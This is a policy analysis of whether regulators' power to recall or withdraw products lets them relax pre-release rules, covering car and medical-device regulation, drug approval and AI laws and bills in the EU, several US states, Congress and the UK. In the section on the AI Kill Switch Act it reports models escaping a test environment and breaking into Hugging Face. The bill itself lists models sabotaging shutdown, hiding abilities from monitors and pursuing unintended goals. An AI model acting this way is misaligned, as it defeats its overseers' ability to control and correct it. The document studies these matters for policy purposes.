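Mashaw and Harfst call the safety benefit of recalls "mysterious and dubious". A survey that NHTSA published in 2008 traced only 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4 per cent, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those came from poor maintenance. Even a perfect recall programme could therefore have prevented only a small share of crashes. A standard can do more, because a seat belt or a stronger door protects people whatever caused the crash. NHTSA attributed about 23,000 lives saved in 2002 to technologies that its standards required. Seven standards, all dating from the early 1970s or before, accounted for 97.5 per cent of those lives. These estimates probably overstate the standards' effect, since carmakers had introduced all of these technologies voluntarily before the agency required them.

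Recalls are also expensive. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that they would cost around $4 billion a year if every owner responded, compared with a midpoint estimate of about $5.5 billion for NHTSA's major rules. They acknowledge a more favourable result from the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva, who estimate with a statistical model that recalling a car model reduces its accidents by about 10 per cent. Mashaw and Harfst also suggest that publicity about recalls helped to create a market for safer cars.

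About a quarter of recalled vehicles never get the repair, even though cars have registered owners and licence plates. This suggests that an order to recall an AI model might not reach every copy.

A 1988 court ruling showed another limit. Earlier in the 1980s, NHTSA had sought a recall of General Motors' X-cars, saying that their rear wheels locked too early under braking. The court refused because the problem was no worse than in comparable cars from other makers. The judges held that if a whole industry's cars had a weakness, the agency had to fix it by writing a standard. A recall power that depends on finding a defect can remove products that are worse than their rivals, but it is of little use against a weakness they all have. Many known weaknesses of AI models, such as their tendency to flatter people, are shared by rival products.

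The Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective*, written after Toyota's recalls for sudden acceleration, points out that relying on recalls usually means people are hurt before anyone fixes the fault. It accepts this for defects that no rule could have anticipated, but criticizes NHTSA for also relying mainly on recalls for defects that a rule could have anticipated.

### Self-driving cars

NHTSA came closest to openly trading pre-release rules for recall power with self-driving cars. In September 2016 it issued voluntary guidelines that asked makers for a letter explaining how they had dealt with 15 areas of safety, and reminded them that it could still recall a defective vehicle. The letters were to go to the agency's chief lawyer, who also oversaw recalls. In Mashaw and Harfst's summary, the agency could not describe a safe self-driving car in advance but could recognize an unsafe one.

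NHTSA had a good reason for not writing a standard. The courts had interpreted the 1966 Act to require that a standard's tests give identical results under identical conditions. A programmer could easily make a car pass a fixed test, and passing would be weak evidence of how the car would behave on real roads. The agency also feared that its old standards, which assumed a human driver, would block useful experiments. It did not know what to require, and the same problem applies to many proposed tests for AI models.

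Carmakers wanted more federal regulation than the agency offered. More than 20 states had introduced their own bills on self-driving cars, and a binding federal standard would have overridden conflicting state standards, which guidelines could not do. The industry also said it was too early for performance requirements. With light federal rules, carmakers still faced rules before sale because the states began to write them.

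### Medical devices: a trade in the statute

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. Tongue depressors and similar items in the lowest class usually need no review. Pacemakers and other devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance, normally from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Most devices in between go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, clearance is much cheaper and quicker than approval and does not usually require clinical data.

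Nearly all new devices use the lighter route, clearance, which a device qualifies for by resembling earlier ones. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted 28,246 clearances and 310 original approvals from 2008 to 2017. Congress created the clearance route in 1976, but the FDA gained the power to order device recalls only in 1990. So the recall power did not cause this concession, the largest in American device regulation.

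Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, but the FDA can order a recall if they fail to act. The agency can also withdraw a device's approval.

In 1997, Congress required the FDA to consider whether the data it would otherwise require before approving a medical device "can be reduced through reliance on postmarket controls" (section 360c(a)(3)(C) in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Classification of devices intended for human use*). The FDA does not have to grant a reduction, and the provision covers only data on whether a device works, not data on whether it is safe. It applies only to the small group of devices that need full approval.

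In *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015), the FDA says that how much data it will accept after approval, rather than before, depends on its authority "to mandate completion of post-approval studies" and to withdraw approval if the device no longer meets the standard. The legal standard for approval stays the same, but because the FDA can act later, it accepts more uncertainty at approval about whether a device meets that standard. The guidance binds neither the agency nor manufacturers.

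The FDA's guidance goes further than the statutory provision by also deferring some safety questions until after approval. The wires that connect a pacemaker to the heart can fail mechanically years after surgery. Since an implant should last about ten years, a complete trial before approval would take a decade. The FDA instead asks for one or two years of data before approval and a five-year study of 1,000 patients afterward.

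In the 1980s, some contact lenses that people wore for up to 30 days without a break caused severe infections of the cornea, and the makers reduced the limit to seven days. When a more breathable material arrived in the late 1990s, manufacturers wanted to restore the 30-day limit. The infection is so rare that no ordinary trial could show whether the new lenses were safer. The FDA accepted a large trial that looked for milder problems, approved the lenses, and required a study after approval covering about 5,000 patient-years of use.

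Some diagnostic tests look for both common and rare infections or mutations, and the manufacturer may have good evidence only for the common ones. The FDA can approve such a test if the software hides the results for the rare ones until the manufacturer has enough data to support them. A developer could release an AI model in the same way, with unproven capabilities switched off. This method restricts the product's design, so it is a poor example of relying on recall alone.

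The FDA sets conditions on letting manufacturers collect data after approval. The evidence available before approval must already show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, and a safeguard essential to that judgment cannot wait for a later study. The agency also warns that patients could suffer if manufacturers do not collect the promised data on time. *FDA Looks to Fine-Tune the Balance Between Premarket Device Data and Postmarket Requirements* (Brennan, 2016) reported that in August 2016 the agency completed a review of every type of device approved this way before 2010. The review looked for data requirements that could move to after approval and for devices that could be put in a lower class.

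### Approving changes before they happen

Software changes far more often than a pacemaker wire, and a manufacturer that had to return to the FDA for every significant update to an AI-enabled device would rarely update it. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve planned changes in advance. Along with the device, the manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and the risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but needs a fresh review for anything outside the plan. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices at the end of 2024. TechTarget reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by July 2025.

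These plans reduce the number of reviews, but the regulator asks for more at the first one, and the manufacturer commits in advance to tests that each update must pass. Under a similar regime, a chatbot developer would have to say before the first release how it would check each new version for faults such as flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, when it released the update that it later rolled back. Approving changes in advance therefore lets developers update quickly without relying on recall, at least for changes they can foresee.

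### What the recall figures can prove

If lighter demands before sale let through worse devices, recalls ought to show it. Several studies have looked, with conflicting results.

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined the 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous, meaning that the fault could cause serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices (71 per cent) had reached the market through clearance, 21 (19 per cent) had received full approval, and eight had been exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the approval process needed reform. Thirteen of the 80 cleared devices belonged to the highest-risk class and should ordinarily have gone through full approval, according to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union*.

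But far more devices take the lighter route, so they would probably account for most recalls even if each was less likely to fail. Dubin and colleagues corrected for this by following every device that came to market over a ten-year period and allowing for how long each had been on sale.

| Route to market, 2008 to 2017 | Devices | Recalled by the end of 2019 | Recalled for the most serious hazards |
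|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Full approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |

At any given time on the market, a fully approved device was 2.7 times as likely to undergo a first recall as a cleared one, and 7.3 times as likely to undergo a recall of the most serious kind. The FDA requires full approval for the devices that are most dangerous when they fail, and it finds more of their faults because it watches them more closely afterwards. The higher recall rates therefore do not mean that stricter review makes devices worse, and the comparison cannot show how many recalls stricter review prevented.

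It would be fairer to compare similar devices that had different amounts of testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. It matched 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all of which had taken the lighter route, to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for cleared devices in general.

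Adjusted for medical specialty, type of company and period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Those companies made about half of the devices and accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors press such companies to launch early, but did not test this. Large companies may also sell more units and keep better track of complaints. The study's numbers came from the FDA's public database, but a spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm them.

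Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied a largely overlapping set of 903 AI-enabled devices and found a weaker link. Devices without information on clinical studies were about 1.4 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, but plausible values ranged from 0.84 to 3.52, so their recall rate could be slightly lower or much higher than that of other devices. Half of the 43 recalled devices had been on the market for more than 458 days before being recalled.

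Recalls also take time to close. Lee and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the recalls they studied were still open at the end of the study, and 20 had been open for more than three years. Hospitals may already have stopped using the faulty versions, since the FDA closes a recall only after paperwork that may lag behind the repair. The study also left out software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so manufacturers may have fixed many other faults quickly and quietly. Lee and colleagues propose stricter conditions, such as a test on patients before clearance, or a clearance that expires unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. With an expiring clearance, the regulator would not have to prove that a product should be withdrawn.

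### Drugs: accelerated approval and Makena

For drugs, the FDA's main power after sale is to withdraw approval. To win approval, a company must usually show in clinical trials that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. During the AIDS epidemic patients were dying while trials ran, and in 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases. This lets a company win approval by showing that its drug has an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as shrinking tumours or lowering the level of virus in the blood. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real. If the trial fails, or the company does not carry it out, the FDA can withdraw approval through a procedure intended to be faster than the ordinary one.

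Accelerated approval is as clear a trade as the device provision, and its terms are easier to see. Patients get a drug years sooner, the company earns money sooner, and the regulator accepts weaker evidence in return for a promise of later proof and an easier way to withdraw the drug. AIDS activists and drug companies wanted faster approval, and the power to withdraw drugs made it acceptable to grant.

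Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, was hard to withdraw after approval. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early. About 36 per cent of those who received the drug delivered before 37 weeks, against 55 per cent of those who received a placebo. The trial had not proved that the drug made babies healthier. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and took until 2018, partly because American women had little reason to risk a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. Most of the participants came from Russia and Ukraine. In March 2019 the company announced that the trial had found no benefit. Eleven per cent of the women on the drug delivered before 35 weeks, against 11.5 per cent of those on placebo, and the babies did no better.

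The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in October 2020. The company used its legal right to a hearing and argued that the drug might still help women at higher risk. At the hearing two years later, the outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the trial results and twelve years after granting it. The company could sell the drug until then.

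The four-year delay came from the procedure and from a company with a strong incentive to use it, not from finding the fault or reaching copies of the drug. The evidence was public, the drug had one approval to cancel, and the agency had decided what it wanted by 2020. A developer that disputes a recall of an AI model would have the same incentive.

Makena was an extreme case, but other confirmatory trials were also late. A September 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and about a third of these were behind schedule. In 2021 the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm, its contested Alzheimer's drug.

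Congress changed the law in December 2022, while the Makena case was still undecided. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. By the date of approval, it must set the trial's conditions, such as enrolment targets and deadlines. Companies must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is an offence. Congress also simplified the process for withdrawing approval. Instead of a formal hearing, the company gets notice, a chance to meet the head of the agency or a deputy, and a written appeal. The FDA also takes public comment and, if the company asks, convenes a meeting of outside advisers, unless advisers have already considered the matter.

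The reform let the FDA demand more before approval because the agency had struggled to act afterwards. Makena only partly fits this explanation. The drug's confirmatory trial began enrolling in 2009, before approval, so the new power to insist on an early start would have changed little, and the simpler withdrawal procedure would have mattered more. Congress could have tried the simpler procedure alone but chose both, which suggests that it no longer trusted withdrawal enough to rely on it so heavily.

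### Whether the power caused the leniency

In the device law, Congress explicitly traded some requirements before approval for powers after it, and the FDA has said that those powers affect how much it asks for before approval. The car regulator also came to rely more on recalls and less on ambitious standards, but courts, politics and perhaps budgets drove that change. Accelerated approval of drugs began as a trade similar to the one for devices, and Congress has since partly reversed it.

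The pressure for leniency came from patients and manufacturers who wanted new treatments sooner, and from carmakers who fought standards in court. The power to withdraw or recall a product later gave regulators a defensible way to yield to this pressure. That power was therefore at most a contributing cause of leniency, and its influence depends on whether people believe it will work. After withdrawal proved slow, Congress tightened the initial requirements, which is the best response in the economic models when correction takes longer.

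In addition to using recalls, the FDA identifies a specific question that remains open at approval, orders the manufacturer to answer it by a certain date, and can withdraw approval if the answer is bad. This is easy to overlook when copying the FDA's approach for AI. NHTSA's guidelines for self-driving cars asked for much less and left the agency to wait for a defect to appear.

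## What AI laws demand before release and allow afterwards

Congress added recall orders to medical device law long after it had created the lighter route to market. AI lawmakers have usually put requirements for release and powers to act afterwards in the same text, and in several places they have since rewritten it. The drafts show which requirements they dropped and whether they added any power to correct models in return.

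### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of these models to keep a technical record of how they trained and tested the model, and to give it to the authorities on request. They must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-weight models don't have to keep the technical record or explain the model to those companies unless it carries "systemic risk".

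The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. This includes the models behind the leading chatbots. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Article 55 further requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

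A provider does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, and it makes the first judgment about whether it has reduced the risks enough. It can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

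*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the powers work in stages. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, begins by demanding documents. It may evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Normally, it would ask the provider to change, restrict, withdraw or recall the model only after these steps.

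Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk only if they are "necessary and appropriate" and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it has to meet only the first condition. Read literally, the text sets a lower bar for a recall than for those milder measures. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate.

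A provider that refuses a request under the article can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

In a notice about its new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Article 93 lets a provider offer commitments during such a dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and close the case, much as it does under competition law.

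Dialogue may well be the fastest way to correct a model, since a willing provider can change one in hours. But it also gives an unwilling provider more time, and neither article contains an emergency procedure. Both articles let the Commission skip the dialogue, but it would then have to build a case with few staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU raise its supervisory staff for general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

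Little in the law's history suggests that lawmakers made release easy in exchange for a full recall power, the trade that the economic models recommend. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted to add some after ChatGPT appeared, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to codes of conduct. Those governments argued that strict rules would hold back innovation and that the law should regulate uses of the technology, not the technology itself. The final text is a compromise between their position and the Parliament's.

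### High-risk systems in the EU

The same Act treats some products much more strictly. Before a company can sell recruitment software or a credit-scoring system in the EU, it must manage the system's risks, document it, arrange human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment. It must also sign a declaration of conformity, mark the product and register it in an EU database. If it skips these formalities, the European Commission's *Article 83* requires the national authority to set a deadline for correcting them. If they remain uncorrected, the authority must restrict, ban, recall or withdraw the system.

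EU authorities can therefore recall both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before release. As with cars, the recall power cannot explain the difference. More likely, the drafters based the strictness of the rules on a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use to assess. So a tool that sorts job applications faces a more formal assessment before release than a model whose misuse could do far more harm.

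That entry test does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an EU regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. The European Commission says consultations in 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges".

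Both reasons for the postponement concern readiness, and they would be equally valid if no authority had the power to recall a system. The postponement also somewhat weakens the recall power, because an authority cannot recall a system for lacking an assessment that nobody yet has to carry out. The powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. Until the end of 2027, the EU will rely on correction after release more than its lawmakers intended, mainly because the standards were late.

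### California gives up two duties at once

California's legislature has written rules for the most capable models twice. The first attempt, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have needed the ability to completely shut down at least the copies of the model it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a disaster, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. It would also have had to report safety incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. If it broke these rules, the state's attorney general could have sued and asked a court to intervene.

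SB 1047 thus treated care before release and the ability to stop a model afterwards as complements. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He thought the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use, and he called for rules based on better evidence.

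Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. The proposed solution was to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it.

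The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after the veto. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities and the risks the developer has assessed. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

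In the new law, legislators cut both the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks and the duty to be able to shut a model down. If they had regarded the two as substitutes, they would have had a reason to keep one when they cut the other. The law also gives the state no power to order a model off the market.

SB 53 replaces some early caution with later learning. Arrow and Fisher's planner benefits from waiting because he can still act on what he learns. California has only part of that advantage, because SB 53 gives the state no way to withdraw a model that a report reveals to be dangerous. Officials would need another existing law or a new one. Singer and colleagues accept that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Their account is friendly to the law, and one member of the writing group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert report that inspired it.

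### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way in half a year. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025 (Gluck 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). That version would have required large developers to write a safety protocol, put safeguards in place before release, and report safety incidents. It would also have barred the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

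Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. In New York, the governor and legislative leaders can agree on "chapter amendments", which the legislature later passes as a separate law. The amendments to this bill came in January 2026, and IAPP's *The new frontier* says Hochul signed them in March. They replaced most of the original with provisions close to California's, removed the ban on release, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York added an office to oversee developers and receive their reports, but gave it no power to recall a model.

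The office slightly strengthens correction after release, but the pressure for the change seems to have come from other concerns. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions concern that companies operating nationwide would face a patchwork of state laws, and IAPP describes the episode as an unusually fast case of other states copying California.

Illinois then added audits through SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies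 Center, sees the three state laws as layers of what looks like a coordinated set, in which California requires transparency, New York creates an oversight office, and Illinois requires audits.

An auditor can tell the public that a developer is breaking its own safety rules, but cannot stop a release. The three states' laws contain many provisions for detecting danger but almost none for acting on it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in these laws and in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

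### Two bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of AI models, but on 23 July 2026 members of the House introduced two bills that would let the federal government stop a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored one of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

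Under this bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model running, cut off all or particular users, and shut the model down. In writing those rules, the department would have to consider a graduated set of "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities and moving its users to an earlier version. The bill requires no test or safety assessment before release, but a company would need a working shutdown procedure before anyone ordered it to use one.

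The department could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. They also include cases where a model sabotages a shutdown, hides an ability from its monitors or pursues a goal that nobody intended, even if they cause no harm. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition a federal appeals court, but the petition would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

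The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two events of summer 2026. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two Anthropic models that were very good at hacking. The bill fits neither event well. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which an escaped model has left. The Anthropic case is harder to fit, because the bill doesn't count a dangerous ability as an incident unless the model has hidden or misused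 it.

Mark Beall, president of a group that backs the bill, argued for a link between recall and leniency in the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026): "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He predicted that developers who can shut their systems down will release faster and enter markets with higher stakes. He may be right, but he supports the bill and gave no evidence for the prediction. Faster release into riskier markets also raises the harm a model can do before anyone shuts it down.

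Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears the opposite effect on safety. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirement and no longer competing to exceed it. Thierer also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. If both objections are right, the power would reassure people without protecting them, and would be a poor reason to relax other precautions. The article also calls the bill a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", which is doubtful because the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

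The other bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines requirements before release with powers afterwards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains its provisions. Any company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or at release. Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those that spend $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess continuously whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

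The Commerce Department could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That would mean a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a short list of causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the department would have to justify the order.

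Each bill covers cases that the other misses. The Kill Switch Act applies only after something has gone wrong, even if nobody was hurt, while the FRONTIER Act can apply before anything goes wrong, but only if the expected harm is enormous. Commerce could also suspend a model's development or internal use, so the emergency power is partly a pre-release rule that officials would apply one model at a time.

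The verifier's work has little effect short of an emergency. If the verifier finds a model's safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent disaster, the emergency power does not apply. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and welcomed the bill, asked Congress to let the government push companies to close such gaps early. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident developers would have to report involve no harm, so the government would see many small failures but could order a halt only over very large ones.

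### Anthropic's essay and Anthropic's draft

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had asked for more in June. Turan (2026) reports an essay in which Amodei compared the most capable models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing and auditing. If a model fell short of high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". This proposal combines testing before release with the power to reverse a release, as aircraft regulation does. Failing the test would be enough to justify withdrawing a model, without proof that a disaster was close. Amodei published the essay two days before the US government made Anthropic suspend two models.

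By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that set a much higher bar for halting a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would require testing, disclosure and evaluation by independent experts, whom the developers could pay. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

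Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the critics that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Since the summer's incidents, the draft had added a provision that would also let a judge stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

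Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters would be permanent. Cimino had compared the proposed court procedure with the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the company, which is close to the rule he wants.

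The notation of the worked example helps to show what is at stake. Let *p* again be the chance that the model is dangerous, and count the harm *h* and the benefit *b* by the day. Each day of waiting for a judge costs *ph* on average, and each day of needless suspension costs (1 − *p*)*b*. Stopping first is better if

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*b*.

With a 10 per cent chance of danger, the daily harm must be more than nine times the daily benefit. If a model is worth $50 million a day to its users, the harm must exceed $450 million a day. Damage of $1 billion within a day or two meets that condition, so the arithmetic supports Mowshowitz for the disasters that the draft describes. But it leaves out the disruption to everyone who depends on the model, and the possibility that officials would threaten a suspension to get their way on something else, which is the abuse that a judge could prevent.

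### A British committee asks for both

The United Kingdom has no statute on the safety of advanced models. Its AI Security Institute tests them, but only with the developers' cooperation. In November 2026 the House of Commons committee that covers business and science published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which the Society for Computers and Law has summarised. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it.

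The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and open their systems to independent evaluators. A material change to a system's abilities, safeguards or uses would require a new assessment. The regulator could require independent checks, pause training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service.

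The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including insufficient safeguards for models "whose release cannot be reversed". It had heard that nobody can reliably recall some models once copies have spread. This is the clearest official statement that the strictness of rules before release should depend on whether recall works. The committee can only make recommendations, which ministers may reject.

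### What lawmakers traded

The table sets each regime's duties before release beside the powers that follow it, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | In force | Documentation, evaluation, risk reduction | Evaluation by the Commission, restriction, withdrawal, recall, fines |
| EU, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Conformity assessment, registration, human oversight | Correction, restriction, withdrawal, recall |
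| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Ban on unreasonable risk, shutdown capability, audits | Incident reports, lawsuits by the state |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and model reports | Incident reports, fines |
| New York RAISE Act, first passed text | Superseded | Safety protocol, ban on unreasonable risk | Incident reports, larger fines |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Starts January 2027 | Published framework and model reports | Incident reports, oversight office, smaller fines |
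| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in 2027 and 2028 | Published framework, independent audits | Incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Shutdown capability | Incident reports, shutdown orders |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Framework, audits, licensed verifiers | Incident reports, emergency suspension |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating in Congress | Testing, disclosure, independent evaluation | Incident reports, suspension by a judge |
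| UK committee's proposal | Recommendation | Safety assessment, independent checks | Incident reports, power to suspend |

AI laws and proposals mostly have either strong rules both before and after release or weak rules at both stages, which suggests that lawmakers do not generally treat the two kinds of rule as substitutes. The British committee wants both strong duties before release and strong powers after it, while the enacted state laws contain neither a barrier to release nor a power to recall. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to recall without testing, but its author, Lieu, does not offer it as a replacement, since he is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

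That pattern is weak evidence against a trade-off, though. A government worried about AI will adopt many rules of both kinds, and one afraid of driving companies away will adopt few, so the two kinds would rise and fall together even if each made the other less necessary. Changes within a single legislature are more informative. California and New York each abandoned a ban on dangerous releases, and neither adopted a recall power instead. In the EU, the recall power covers both kinds of product, but their duties before release still differ.

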